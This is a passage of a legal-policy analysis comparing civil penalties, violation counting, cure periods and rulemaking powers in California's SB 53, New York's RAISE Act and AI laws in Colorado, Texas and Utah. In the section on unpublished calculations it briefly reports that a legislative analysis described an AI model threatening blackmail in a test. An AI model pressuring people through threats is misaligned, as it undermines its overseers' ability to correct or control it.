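In the mildest category, a first-time violator also had 30 days to fix the violation after the attorney general notified it. A developer that published a report ten days late because it misread the deadline would have owed nothing. One that endangered lives by knowingly hiding test results could have owed $1 million, and $10 million if it did so again. The scale gave a company that had made a small mistake good reason not to commit a worse violation to hide it. But the attorney general would have had to prove what the company knew and how much danger it had created, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

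By September 5 Wiener had replaced the scale with a single cap of $1 million. In its analysis for the September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the reduction from $10 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponent had asked for it. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the larger duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excused false statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith. The changes also kept assessments of risks from internal use confidential and withdrew the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered.

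The enacted text of SB 53 kept the $1 million figure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Some summaries still give $10 million, a figure from the July scale that never became law.

In a joint letter on the amended bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a $1 million fine "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error. They repeated an earlier request for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, and wanted enforcement to focus on material failures. The groups had a point. The amendments had cut the top penalty tenfold, but only for repeat violations that were both deliberate and dangerous. The cap for a first violation of that kind stayed at $1 million. For an innocent, harmless mistake, the cap rose from $10,000 to $1 million and the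 30-day grace period was removed. A judge who must consider severity is unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for a clerical error, but the July text had not allowed a fine that large.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that the bill would legally require what Anthropic and several competitors already did voluntarily, so that no laboratory could gain an advantage by cutting back on safety disclosures. It counted monetary penalties for broken commitments among the bill's useful features. SB 53 also resembles the proposal Anthropic had made a year earlier. The developer writes its own plan, the state enforces publication, honesty and adherence, and incident reports are due within 15 days, the period Anthropic had suggested in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. But SB 53 omits the other half of that proposal, which would have made a poor safety plan count against a developer in court after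 a catastrophe.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the final version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, and the bill became law on September 29. The bill received eight more votes than the 21 needed for a majority in the 40-seat Senate. Governor Newsom's approval was probably harder to win than the Senate's.

### The RAISE Act, from $10 million to $1 million

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and up to $30 million for later ones. The act then covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training a model, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by the legislative tracking firm MultiState. The maximum penalties are 10 percent and 30 percent of that threshold, so New York's drafters may have converted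 SB 1047's percentages into fixed sums, though no documented statement connects the two. If they did, they lost the link between the penalty and the cost of training, since a $10 million cap is 10 percent of a $100 million training run but only 1 percent of a $1 billion one.

The bill then went through a stage of negotiation that California does not have, which MultiState described in June 2025, a few days after the vote. New York's legislature traditionally holds a bill until the governor asks for it, so Governor Kathy Hochul could delay her decision until the end of the year. She could also offer to sign in return for "chapter amendments", a second bill making the changes she wanted. Legislators are not legally required to pass the second bill once she has signed the first, but they have always done so. Hochul had obtained such changes to roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more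 than any previous governor. MultiState expected technology companies to lobby her as hard as they had lobbied Newsom over SB 1047.

The New York legislature passed the second bill, S. 8828, in 2026, and it became law that March. It repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both caps are a tenth of the earlier figures, and the cap for a repeat violation is still three times the cap for a first, as in SB 1047. MultiState had reported that the June version banned developers from releasing a model they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new article omits that ban. The starting date moved from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027.

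S. 8828 does not explain the lower caps or identify who asked for them. The state also gained from the bill, which requires large developers to fund the office that administers the law, in shares that the Department of Financial Services sets, and to file a statement of who owns them. If a developer files no statement or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. The fine is small, since a company would owe $1 million only after 1,000 days. The office's funding may matter more, because it pays for staff who could notice when a report is missing.

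### The same violation under each text

Comparing the largest figures overstates how much California scaled back penalties for most violations. The table gives the maximum civil penalty for a large developer that publishes a required safety document late by mistake or knowingly withholds it. The SB 1047 figures are based on an assumed training cost of between $100 million and $1 billion.

| Text | Late by mistake, no danger | Knowingly withheld, imminent danger to life | The same again |
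|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | None | $10 million to $100 million | $30 million to $300 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 scale | $10,000, or nothing if fixed in 30 days | $1 million | $10 million |
| SB 53, enacted | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

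In September 2025 the Assembly committee described SB 53's penalty as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. That is correct for the two columns on the right, but SB 53 is stricter in the first column, because SB 1047 imposed no penalty for a harmless omission. The two bills punish largely different things. SB 1047 reserved its fines for violations that had hurt somebody or were about to, while SB 53 fines a company for failing to publish, report or keep its commitments, whether or not harm follows. A fine for such a failure can reasonably be smaller, just as a fine for a substandard chemical tank can be smaller than a fine for one that has burst.

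New York's reduction is harder to defend on these grounds. Both versions of the RAISE Act penalised transparency failures, so the legislature cut the fine to a tenth of its original amount without applying it to a less harmful kind of violation.

### Did the lower caps buy anything?

Defenders of the lower caps can point out that California had no law on frontier models after the veto and has one now. The committee's list also shows that Wiener made the concessions in response to opponents. The trade associations acknowledged that the recent amendments brought "meaningful improvements".

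But the lower cap was one of about a dozen concessions, and it is impossible to tell whether the bill would have failed without it. The veto message had criticised other things. The three trade associations still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Dropping the audits or raising the revenue threshold seems at least as likely to have done most to reassure the industry, since both reduced what companies would have to do every year, while a company that complies pays no fine. The same trade associations did complain, however, that a threshold based on a developer's size would miss small companies with dangerous models.

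In New York, both houses had already approved $10 million and $30 million, so the lower amounts were not needed to win a majority there. They may have been needed to win Governor Hochul's signature, but this is only a reasonable guess because nobody has published an account of what she would have accepted.

The other argument for the cuts is uniformity. Anthropic told California's legislators that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, and companies have good reason to want states to agree on definitions and deadlines. If two states define an incident differently, a developer has to check each event twice and perhaps write two reports. Different fines create no such work, because a company that publishes its framework on time does the same thing whether the penalty for failing to is $1 million or $10 million. New York's law still differs from California's anyway, since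 it kept a higher cap for repeat violations and a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois then added a yearly outside audit, which burdens a company that obeys the law much more than a larger fine would. Uniformity was therefore a good reason for New York to copy California's definitions but a poor reason to copy its $1 million cap.

The two states have the same cap but apply it separately, so a developer that withholds the same document in both could face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each, or $2 million in all. This slightly offsets the cut in penalties.

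The argument that the fines are now too small rests on the expected penalty. When a legislature cuts a fine from $10 million to $1 million, the chance of punishment has to rise tenfold to keep the expected penalty the same, which is impossible if that chance was already above 10 percent. New York's new office might detect more violations than the attorney general would have found alone, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely.

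The critics are right that $1 million is too little to hold back a valuable release, but the larger penalties that legislators gave up would often have been too small as well. A fine would have to exceed $27 million to stop the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue from releasing a model a day early. Among the fixed amounts, only New York's original $30 million for repeat violations is high enough. The $10 million in SB 53's July scale would have fallen well short, and it applied only to a second deliberate and dangerous violation. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties could have exceeded the threshold, reaching $100 million for a $1 billion training run, but only once the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

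### No published calculation

The legislative documents suggest that legislators reached these amounts by bargaining and choosing round numbers. The committee's 29-page September analysis of SB 53 describes AI-assisted pathogens, cyberattacks and a model that threatened blackmail in a test. Its one paragraph on enforcement does not estimate what a company might gain from a violation, how often the state would catch one, or how much harm a missing report might do. The July analysis explains why a deliberate violation should carry a larger penalty than an innocent one, but not why the steps should be $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. Each is ten times the one before, so the amounts look more like a convention than the result of a calculation. When Wiener presented the amended bill to his colleagues, in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he mentioned the $1 million penalty in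 one sentence among the other amendments.

The changes to SB 1047 more strongly suggest that legislators did not use the economists' formula to set the amounts. In August 2024 the bill's author amended it so that the state could fine developers only for violations that had caused harm or imminent danger. Under the formula, this should change the size of the fine, because the remaining violations do much more harm on average and the state is more likely to notice them. But the percentages stayed at 10 and 30, as they had when the bill's base was reduced from all development costs to the cost of computing power alone. In New York, the legislature divided both of its earlier figures by ten, although nothing suggests that violations had become ten times less harmful or ten times easier to detect.

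Legislators or their staff may have made private estimates. The cost of delaying a new model would have been one of the easier figures to obtain, since developers can calculate it. Neither Anthropic's letters on the two bills nor the trade associations' objections to SB 53, as the committee reprinted them, include that figure.

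## Drafting the penalty clause

The $1 million cap in California and New York applies to a single violation, so a company could owe more in total. The total depends on how the court counts violations, whether later violations carry higher penalties, and whether the company gets a chance to fix the problem first. Legislators can decide these points in the penalty clause or leave them to a judge, and New York's legislature left several open.

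### What counts as one violation

The unit of violation is whatever the law counts as one violation, such as one missing document, one day of delay or one affected person, and it can matter more than the cap. In 1999 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds gave away cigarettes at events on public land in California, which state law largely banned. The California Court of Appeal, in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, upheld a penalty of $14,826,200 for giving them to 14,834 people, or about $1,000 a person. If the whole promotion had counted as one violation, the same rate would have produced a penalty of about $1,000.

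Colorado's penalty also grows with the number of people affected. A breach of SB 26-189, the state's law on automated decisions, is a deceptive trade practice. The *Civil penalties* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes sets a penalty for such practices of up to $20,000 for each consumer or transaction, and the National Law Review gives the same figure for the new law. A landlord who rejects 50 applicants without the required explanation could therefore owe $1 million, the maximum for a frontier developer's first violation in New York. An employer that did the same to 10,000 applicants could owe $200 million, subject to exceptions elsewhere in the section.

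The employer with 10,000 applicants would once have faced a much smaller maximum penalty. The 2018 edition of the Colorado Revised Statutes set a maximum of $2,000 per violation and $500,000 for any related series of violations. The Colorado General Assembly later raised the maximum per violation to $20,000 in its *Consumer Protection Act*, and the limit on a related series no longer appears beside it. If that limit had stayed, the employer's total would still stop at $500,000 despite the tenfold increase.

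Utah's rules on chatbots set a low maximum fine per violation but don't define what counts as one violation. A business must tell a customer that they are talking to AI if the customer clearly asks. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the head of the state's consumer protection division impose up to $2,500 for each violation without going to court. If a badly configured chatbot fails to disclose this in 400 conversations, the maximum fine is $1 million if each conversation is a violation, but $2,500 if the chatbot itself counts as a single violation.

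When the Utah division sues instead, the court can also order disgorgement, which means giving up the money received through the violation. A company that loses its gain G as well as paying the fine F complies when

p × (F + G) > G

With a 50% chance of punishment, the fine then has to exceed only G, instead of twice G. Disgorgement suits a business that earned fees from customers it misled. It works less well against a developer that skipped a safety test, because the developer's gain is mostly saved time and there may be no identifiable payment to give up.

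In New York, section 1427 of the RAISE Act lists four kinds of failure: not publishing or transmitting a compliant document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework. The same conduct can fall under more than one. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test whether each model can help with biological weapons. It skips the test, claims in its transparency report that the test took place, and later fails to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general could count three violations, with a maximum penalty of $7 million if the first is capped at $1 million and the other two at $3 million each. The attorney general could arguably add a fourth, on the ground that a report containing a false summary is not a "compliant document", which would bring the maximum to $10 million. The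 developer would reply that the false statement and the defective report are the same act.

### First and subsequent violations in New York

Section 1427, as printed by the New York State Senate, sets a maximum of $1 million "for a first violation" and $3 million "per subsequent violation". It does not define "subsequent violation". If the attorney general sued a developer once over ten failures, it is unclear whether the higher maximum would apply to any of them.

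| How the court reads the clause | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The ten failures are a single violation | 1 × $1 million | $1 million |
| A violation is subsequent only after an earlier judgment, and there is none | 10 × $1 million | $10 million |
| Every violation after the first is subsequent | $1 million + 9 × $3 million | $28 million |
| A court has already penalised the developer in an earlier case | 10 × $3 million | $30 million |

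The wording best fits the $28 million reading. Only one violation can be the first, and "per" suggests that the court should count the rest one by one. But repeat offenders are usually penalized more because they ignored a warning, and a developer facing its first lawsuit may never have received one. The $28 million reading also doesn't work if the developer missed a single deadline for ten documents, since none of those violations came after another. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) repeats the two amounts without choosing between the readings.

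Legislators could have avoided the problem with one more sentence. Another penalty clause in the Colorado Revised Statutes lets the state double a $1,000 penalty only if it finds, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that the person broke the same provision before. An agency can also define a repeat violation by rule. Colorado fines employers who let their workers' compensation insurance lapse, and the daily rate is higher for "a second and subsequent violation". Each day counts as a separate violation, so the statute, read literally, could apply the higher rate from the second day of an employer's first lapse. But the state's rule reserved that rate for a second or later lapse, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado Department of Labor and Employment v. Dami Hospitality* (2019).

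DIGIT could try something similar, since it can write rules to implement the whole RAISE Act. But the attorney general brings the cases under section 1427, and a court would still have to decide whether DIGIT's definition fits the statute. The same question may arise in other states. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) gives the same two amounts for a frontier bill, with the higher one for "any subsequent violations". KSL reported in *Utah built a shield against AI harm* that the session ended without the bill passing.

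### Penalties that grow by the day

A framework that appears 300 days late could count as one violation or 300. Under the $28 million reading of "subsequent", 300 violations would carry a maximum of $898 million. A court would probably count one violation, because the legislature explicitly counted days in the next section but not in section 1427. The Supreme Court of California relied on the same kind of contrast in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (2005), which does not bind New York courts. It reasoned that when a legislature uses materially different language in related provisions, it normally intends different meanings. But the opinion also says that, in doubtful cases, courts should broadly interpret civil laws that protect the public, which would favor counting 300 violations.

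If lateness is a single violation, a developer that has missed its deadline has little reason to hurry, unless the judge treats a longer delay as more severe. The maximum penalty is $1 million whether the developer is two days late or 300. With a daily penalty, the developer owes more for each further day of delay.

Section 1428 sets a daily penalty, but for a minor duty. Developers must renew an ownership statement every two years, and DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, if the statement is missing or false. This is in addition to any other penalty under the act. Pozza and colleagues count the ownership statement among the documents whose absence the attorney general can also penalise, so a developer that ignored the duty for a year could owe $1 million to the attorney general and $365,000 to DIGIT.

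Section 1428 is loosely drafted. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the act defines only a "large frontier developer", where "large" refers to the company's revenue. A developer that does not pay its share of DIGIT's costs faces a charge equal to the amount owed. That charge could be the original debt, in which case late payment costs nothing extra, or an additional penalty, in which case the developer pays the amount twice.

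Texas makes more use of daily penalties. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, known as HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things it bans AI systems that somebody builds or deploys with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. It has three ranges:

| Kind of violation in Texas | Minimum | Maximum |
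|---|---|---|
| Curable but not cured, or a breach of a written statement that the company has cured it | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Incurable | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Continuing | $2,000 a day | $40,000 a day |

At the top daily rate, the penalty for a violation reaches $1 million in 25 days and $14.6 million in a year. A company that continues the violation can owe far more in Texas than the $1 million it would face for a single first violation in New York, even though Texas's other amounts look small. The minimums, which are unusual among these laws, prevent a judge from imposing a token $500 penalty, but also from sparing a tiny business that made an honest mistake. The lowest range is so narrow that the judge has almost no discretion over the amount.

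### State of mind and severity

Most of Texas's bans depend on intent. If a hiring tool rejects far more women than men, that difference alone does not prove a violation. The attorney general must show that the company intended to discriminate unlawfully, and very few companies put such an intention in writing. Texas also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and it excuses one that discovers the violation through its own testing, through feedback from others, or through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognised risk framework. This defence removes one reason for companies to avoid looking for problems but, as written, does not require them to fix what they find.

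New York requires no proof of intent for most failures, so a developer violates the act even if it merely forgets to publish its framework. The exception is for false or misleading statements, which carry no penalty if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. In Utah, a business cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that the AI made the statement, an excuse that will probably become common.

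Without a test of intent, only the size of the penalty can distinguish a slip from a cover-up. Section 1427 requires the judge to base the amount on "the severity of the violation" but lists no factors. It is unclear whether severity includes the company's motives or only the harm. The antitrust provisions of the Colorado Revised Statutes offer a fuller model. They direct the judge to consider, among other things, how many consumers the violation affected, whether it was isolated or part of a pattern, whether it was wilful, and whether the defendant tried to conceal it. The judge must also consider whether the penalty will deter a defendant of that size and wealth.

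Two of these factors would be especially useful in a frontier law. Raising the penalty for concealment would supply some of the marginal deterrence that a single cap lacks. Considering size and wealth would let a judge start near the cap for the largest companies, though a $1 million cap would still keep the penalty small relative to their resources.

### Who can be fined, and who can sue

Section 1427 applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report critical safety incidents. The $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned $100 million last year and is earning $5 billion this year stays outside the clause until January. Because revenue in this industry can grow that fast, a company may still be outside the clause when it first releases a leading model.

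The act also counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, so a company cannot avoid that classification by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. But it does not make those affiliates liable for the penalty, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed in some cases. If the subsidiary that trained the model has few assets, the state may win a judgment but be unable to collect it.

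Colorado's consumer protection law applies to anyone who violates it "or causes another to violate" it, which might include a software supplier whose false documentation led a landlord to send false explanations. In Texas, if a court has found a licensed professional or business in violation and the attorney general recommends it, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke the licence and add a penalty of up to $100,000. A doctor would probably fear losing the licence more than paying the fine, but frontier developers need no such licence. Texas also rules out civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. That exemption would badly weaken a frontier law, since some of the risks those laws address come from models that a developer uses only internally.

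Texas, like New York and Colorado, gives private individuals no new right to sue. The argument for private suits is that they raise the chance of punishment, because an applicant who receives no explanation knows it at once, while the attorney general may never hear of it. The argument against them is strongest where the law multiplies penalties per person. A lawyer representing 10,000 applicants could threaten a $200 million claim over a badly worded letter, and most companies would settle even if they had done nothing wrong. Private suits would also do little to enforce the frontier laws, since a missing safety framework injures nobody in particular and outsiders rarely know that an unreported incident occurred. A state that wanted more cases could allow private suits for actual losses while leaving the per-violation penalties to its attorney general.

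### Excessive fines and fair notice

The Eighth Amendment bans "excessive fines". In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the ban also applies to the states. Later that year, the Colorado Supreme Court decided that it protects companies too. A fine violates the ban if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Courts apply this test cautiously because choosing punishments is mainly the legislature's job.

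The Colorado case concerned Dami Hospitality, a Denver motel with four to ten employees that had gone without workers' compensation insurance for long periods. Fines of $250 to $500 a day over 1,698 days came to $841,200. The owner said the total exceeded the motel's gross annual income and that no worker had ever had an accident there. The court held that a company's ability to pay is relevant. But because the statute made each day a separate violation, the court ruled that the test applies to each daily fine, not to the total. It sent the case back for more evidence.

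Justice Samour disagreed with that last step. In his partial dissent at the Colorado Supreme Court, he pointed out that the motel had objected to the $841,200 total, never to the individual fines of $250 or $500. His approach seems closer to the purpose of the ban, since the total is what ruins a business. The majority's rule lets legislatures protect large penalties by building them from many small ones. That rule may well extend to SB 26-189, which treats each consumer as a separate violation. A court would then ask whether $20,000 is grossly disproportional for one missing explanation, rather than whether $200 million is for 10,000 of them.

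In California's leading case, the state supreme court agreed that R.J. Reynolds had broken the law by giving away free cigarettes but found that the $14.8 million penalty might be unconstitutional. California courts weigh four factors: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. R.J. Reynolds could obviously pay, but its culpability was less clear. The statute allowed giveaways on public land leased for a private function if a guard kept minors out. The company had kept minors out of its own enclosed area, but the court agreed with the state that the law required keeping them out of the whole event.

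According to the Supreme Court of California summary, the court therefore sent the case back to determine whether the company believed in good faith that it was obeying the law, and whether the attorney general delayed telling it otherwise so that penalties would accumulate.

The frontier laws' penalties are unlikely to exceed these limits. Even $28 million is at most 5.6 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The laws also aim to prevent enormous harm, although a developer could argue that one late document caused none of it. Small businesses facing Colorado's per-person penalties or Texas's minimums have a better chance of challenging them successfully.

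A state must also give fair notice, which means its law must have made reasonably clear what it forbade before the state punishes anyone. Frontier developers would struggle to claim a lack of fair notice when they break a specific promise, because they wrote the promise themselves. They could more easily use this defence against a claim that their framework did not describe something "in detail". In Colorado the difficult term is "materially influence", which decides whether the automated-decision law applies. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) asked the public which objective indicators could show material influence, and what makes human review "commercially reasonable". Rules that answer these questions would weaken a later defence of vagueness. But the deadline for the mandatory rules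 is January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin, so businesses may have very little time to read them.

Other states give notice in different ways. In Texas, a defendant that believes in good faith it has complied can ask for an expedited hearing or a ruling on what the law means. Utah's safe harbor protects a business from enforcement action under the disclosure rules if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it. A safe harbor puts little burden on businesses or the state when the duty is this simple. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for a frontier AI framework, where the right safeguards depend on the model.

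### Cure periods

A cure period is the most direct form of notice. The attorney general tells a company what it has done wrong, and the company avoids a penalty if it fixes the problem in time. Colorado and Texas both allow 60 days. Section 1427 in New York has no cure period, and California's legislature dropped a 30-day cure period for innocent, harmless mistakes before passing SB 53.

Cure periods make sense when a law is new and covers many small parties. A landlord who has misread the rule on explanations will usually correct the letter once someone points out the error, so applicants get better letters sooner than they would after a two-year lawsuit. The warning also helps the state, because a company that carries on after receiving it in writing can no longer claim that it did not know. An early warning also avoids the kind of delay that worried the California court. Dami's fines had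 been building up for years before the agency first wrote to it about the later lapses.

The objection to a cure period is that it makes the first violation free. Suppose an employer saves $5,000 a month by sending no explanations, and the attorney general has a 2 percent chance of noticing in any month. On average, the employer will save $250,000 over 50 months before the notice arrives. It can then start sending explanations and pay no penalty. Raising the penalty from $20,000 to $2 million would not change this, because the employer never pays it. A notice would also deter other companies less than a fine if they resemble the paper mills, which reacted to fines but not to notices.

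The Colorado General Assembly tried to address this objection. Its final text lets the attorney general skip the cure period if the office can show that the violation was knowing or repeated, so the employer in the example would lose its protection if an internal email revealed the plan. The exception is weaker against a company that deliberately avoids learning what the law requires. Texas has no such exception, so even a deliberate violator gets 60 days to fix the violation. Because most of the Texas bans require intent, many of the companies that benefit will be deliberate violators.

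Some violations cannot be cured. A framework published late is still useful, but a report of a dangerous incident that arrives two months late may be useless, and explaining a rejection to a rental applicant after the apartment has gone to someone else does not get the applicant the apartment. In Colorado, the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible. The enforcement section does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether an employer must write to everyone it has rejected or only improve its future letters. Texas requires more proof: the company must submit a written statement with supporting documents and make any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. But breaching that statement carries the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as failing to cure, so a company loses little by promising a cure it does not intend to carry out, unless daily penalties also apply.

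A temporary cure period seems right for Colorado's automated-decision law and wrong for incident reporting by frontier developers. There are only a few such developers, they employ lawyers to follow these statutes, and a report's value depends on how quickly it is made. For their paperwork duties, a better compromise would let a judge reduce the penalty when a developer promptly corrects a violation, without requiring the judge to waive it entirely. Colorado already has a similar rule for violations that come to light during a case, which lets a court lower the penalty if the violation is cured within 60 days.

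Colorado's right to cure ends on January 1, 2030. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, limits the right to actions the attorney general starts before that date, so a business that breaks the law in late 2029 may face a suit in 2030 without warning. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators how many cure periods the office offered and how many businesses failed to use them. But that reporting duty expires with the right to cure because both are in the same subsection. Legislators deciding whether to renew the cure period will therefore have only two reports, from January 2028 and January 2029.

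## Deciding who may write the rules

Some of the duties these penalties enforce are vague, and others depend on numbers that may go out of date. Somebody has to decide what it means for a New York developer to describe its safeguards "in detail", and whether 10^26 operations will still be a sensible threshold in 2028. A legislature can make such decisions itself or authorise somebody else to make them by rule. Colorado's legislature chose the attorney general, who also brings the lawsuits, and New York's chose a financial regulator. An earlier version of California's bill also gave the attorney general rulemaking power, but legislators removed it before the final vote.

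### The power California dropped

Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the 10^26 threshold could have been temporary. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, starting January 1, 2027, a regulation by the attorney general would have defined which developers the law covered. If the regulation was late, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in place until the attorney general adopted it.

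The attorney general could have updated the definition every year, after considering the thresholds in federal and international rules and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. The definition had to be simple enough for a company to tell before training whether the law would cover it, and outsiders had to be able to check the answer. It could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. An attorney general who concluded that developers with fewer resources or less advanced models were dangerous had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. Wiener said the governor's own expert group had recommended a power to adjust the bill's scope.

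By September the legislature had replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, taking back the decision itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among the concessions to opponents. In making its recommendations, the department must consider almost exactly the same factors, and must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

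Other California officials have narrower powers. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and can adopt regulations only to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. The attorney general files lawsuits and publishes a yearly summary of whistleblower reports. Cities and counties cannot specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, because the California Legislature overrode any such local law adopted since the start of 2025.

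### Section 1429 in New York

Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It also lets DIGIT "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident and copies of frameworks, which developers must currently publish but need not send to the state.

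DIGIT's authority to "consider" new requirements seems to include imposing them, since the sentence is in a section headed "rulemaking authority" and an agency doesn't need permission to study something. A developer could argue that "consider" allows only study, but that reading seems weak. If DIGIT can impose new requirements, violating them could bring penalties, because the penalty clause covers any document required "under this article", which arguably includes documents that DIGIT requires by rule. DIGIT could then attach a million-dollar penalty to a duty that no legislator had voted on.

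DIGIT also has some smaller powers over paperwork. It decides what else a developer's ownership statement must contain. A large developer must send its summaries of internal risks every three months unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. In California, the developer chooses its own reasonable schedule and tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

### Colorado's compulsory rules

The Colorado General Assembly ordered the state's attorney general to write rules on how businesses explain adverse automated decisions, and to have them ready by the day the duties begin. The attorney general must write them even if the office would rather spend the staff time on lawsuits, whereas DIGIT could decide that no rules are needed. The legislature had already created the duty to explain, so the attorney general only specifies what a good explanation contains.

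### Filling in a duty and creating one

State constitutions give the legislature the power to make laws, and each state's courts set their own limits on how much of that power it may delegate. California courts ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy itself and gave adequate directions for carrying it out. In *Cottrell v. City and County of Denver* (1981), the Colorado Supreme Court asked whether the standards and safeguards in the statute and in the agency's own procedures together protect people from uncontrolled discretion.

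The power that California dropped would probably have passed the state's test. Legislators had decided to regulate rich developers at the frontier, told the attorney general what to consider, and prohibited extending the law to other companies. The committee did not mention any constitutional doubt when explaining the power's removal.

New York's courts also look closely at whether an agency has exceeded the power it received. In the leading case, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's Public Health Council had used a very general power over public health to ban smoking in many indoor public places. New York's highest court struck down the ban. The council had weighed health against business interests without guidance from the legislature, and had written a complete policy instead of filling in the details of an existing one. Legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same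 issue, and the court saw no special health expertise in the council's choices. The court used the same reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

A rule fills in a duty if it tells a company how to do something the statute already requires. It creates a duty if it requires something the company could lawfully have left undone before the rule. DIGIT can create duties only where the legislature has authorised it to, and section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication. The table applies this distinction to some rules DIGIT might consider.

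| Possible DIGIT rule | What it does | Would it survive in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Specify what counts as describing cybersecurity "in detail" | Fills in a duty | Very likely |
| Require a follow-up report 30 days after an incident | Creates a reporting duty | Likely, since section 1429 mentions such information |
| Make developers publish whether they can shut down their models | Creates a publication duty | Probably |
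| Make developers build a way to shut down their models | Creates a technical duty | Probably not |
| Require a yearly outside audit, as Illinois does | Creates a duty to hire an auditor | Probably not |
| Cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Contradicts the statute | No |

The question about shutdown may soon matter, because Governor Hochul has raised the possibility of the state investigating an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DIGIT could probably collect information about such switches, but requiring one would almost certainly take a new law. DIGIT would have an even weaker legal case for reviving the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because the legislature passed that ban in 2025 and then repealed it.

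### Changing the 10^26 threshold

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases its first model, which can give expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. Better methods let the developer train it with only 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Neither California's law nor New York's covers the model, and the two states would have to take different steps to change that.

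Under the July version of SB 53, California's attorney general could have acted alone, drafting a new definition and publishing it with reasons. California's ordinary procedure then gives the public at least 45 days to comment and a separate state office 30 working days to review the final text. With time added to draft the rule and answer the comments, the new threshold might have taken effect in the autumn of 2027. The attorney general's definition could have covered the developer in the example because it is rich and at the frontier. If it had been a start-up with almost no revenue, the matter would have gone to the legislature.

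Under the law as enacted, the legislature has to act in every case:

1. The Department of Technology studies the evidence and sends its recommendations to legislators. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027, too early for this model, and the second a year later.
2. A legislator introduces a bill, both houses pass it, and the governor signs it.
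3. The new threshold normally takes effect on the following January 1, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make it urgent.

Legislators who acted at once could change the threshold by January 2028. If they waited for the second report, the change would come in January 2029, almost two years after the model's release.

New York's route is similar, because the legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the act's definitions, which DIGIT cannot change. DIGIT can recommend amendments in its yearly reports, but the first report is not due until January 2028. An amendment could then take as long as the RAISE Act, whose duties start eighteen months after it passed, or much less if everyone agreed on it.

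DIGIT could, however, write rules on how to count operations. The act does not mention computing power spent on generating training data with another model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for producing the data. The act would apply if DIGIT counted both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counted only the training. DIGIT would say it was filling in a definition, the developer would reply that making data is not training, and a court could reasonably side with either. No such rule would bring the pathogen model under the act if its developer had used only 5 × 10^25 operations for everything.

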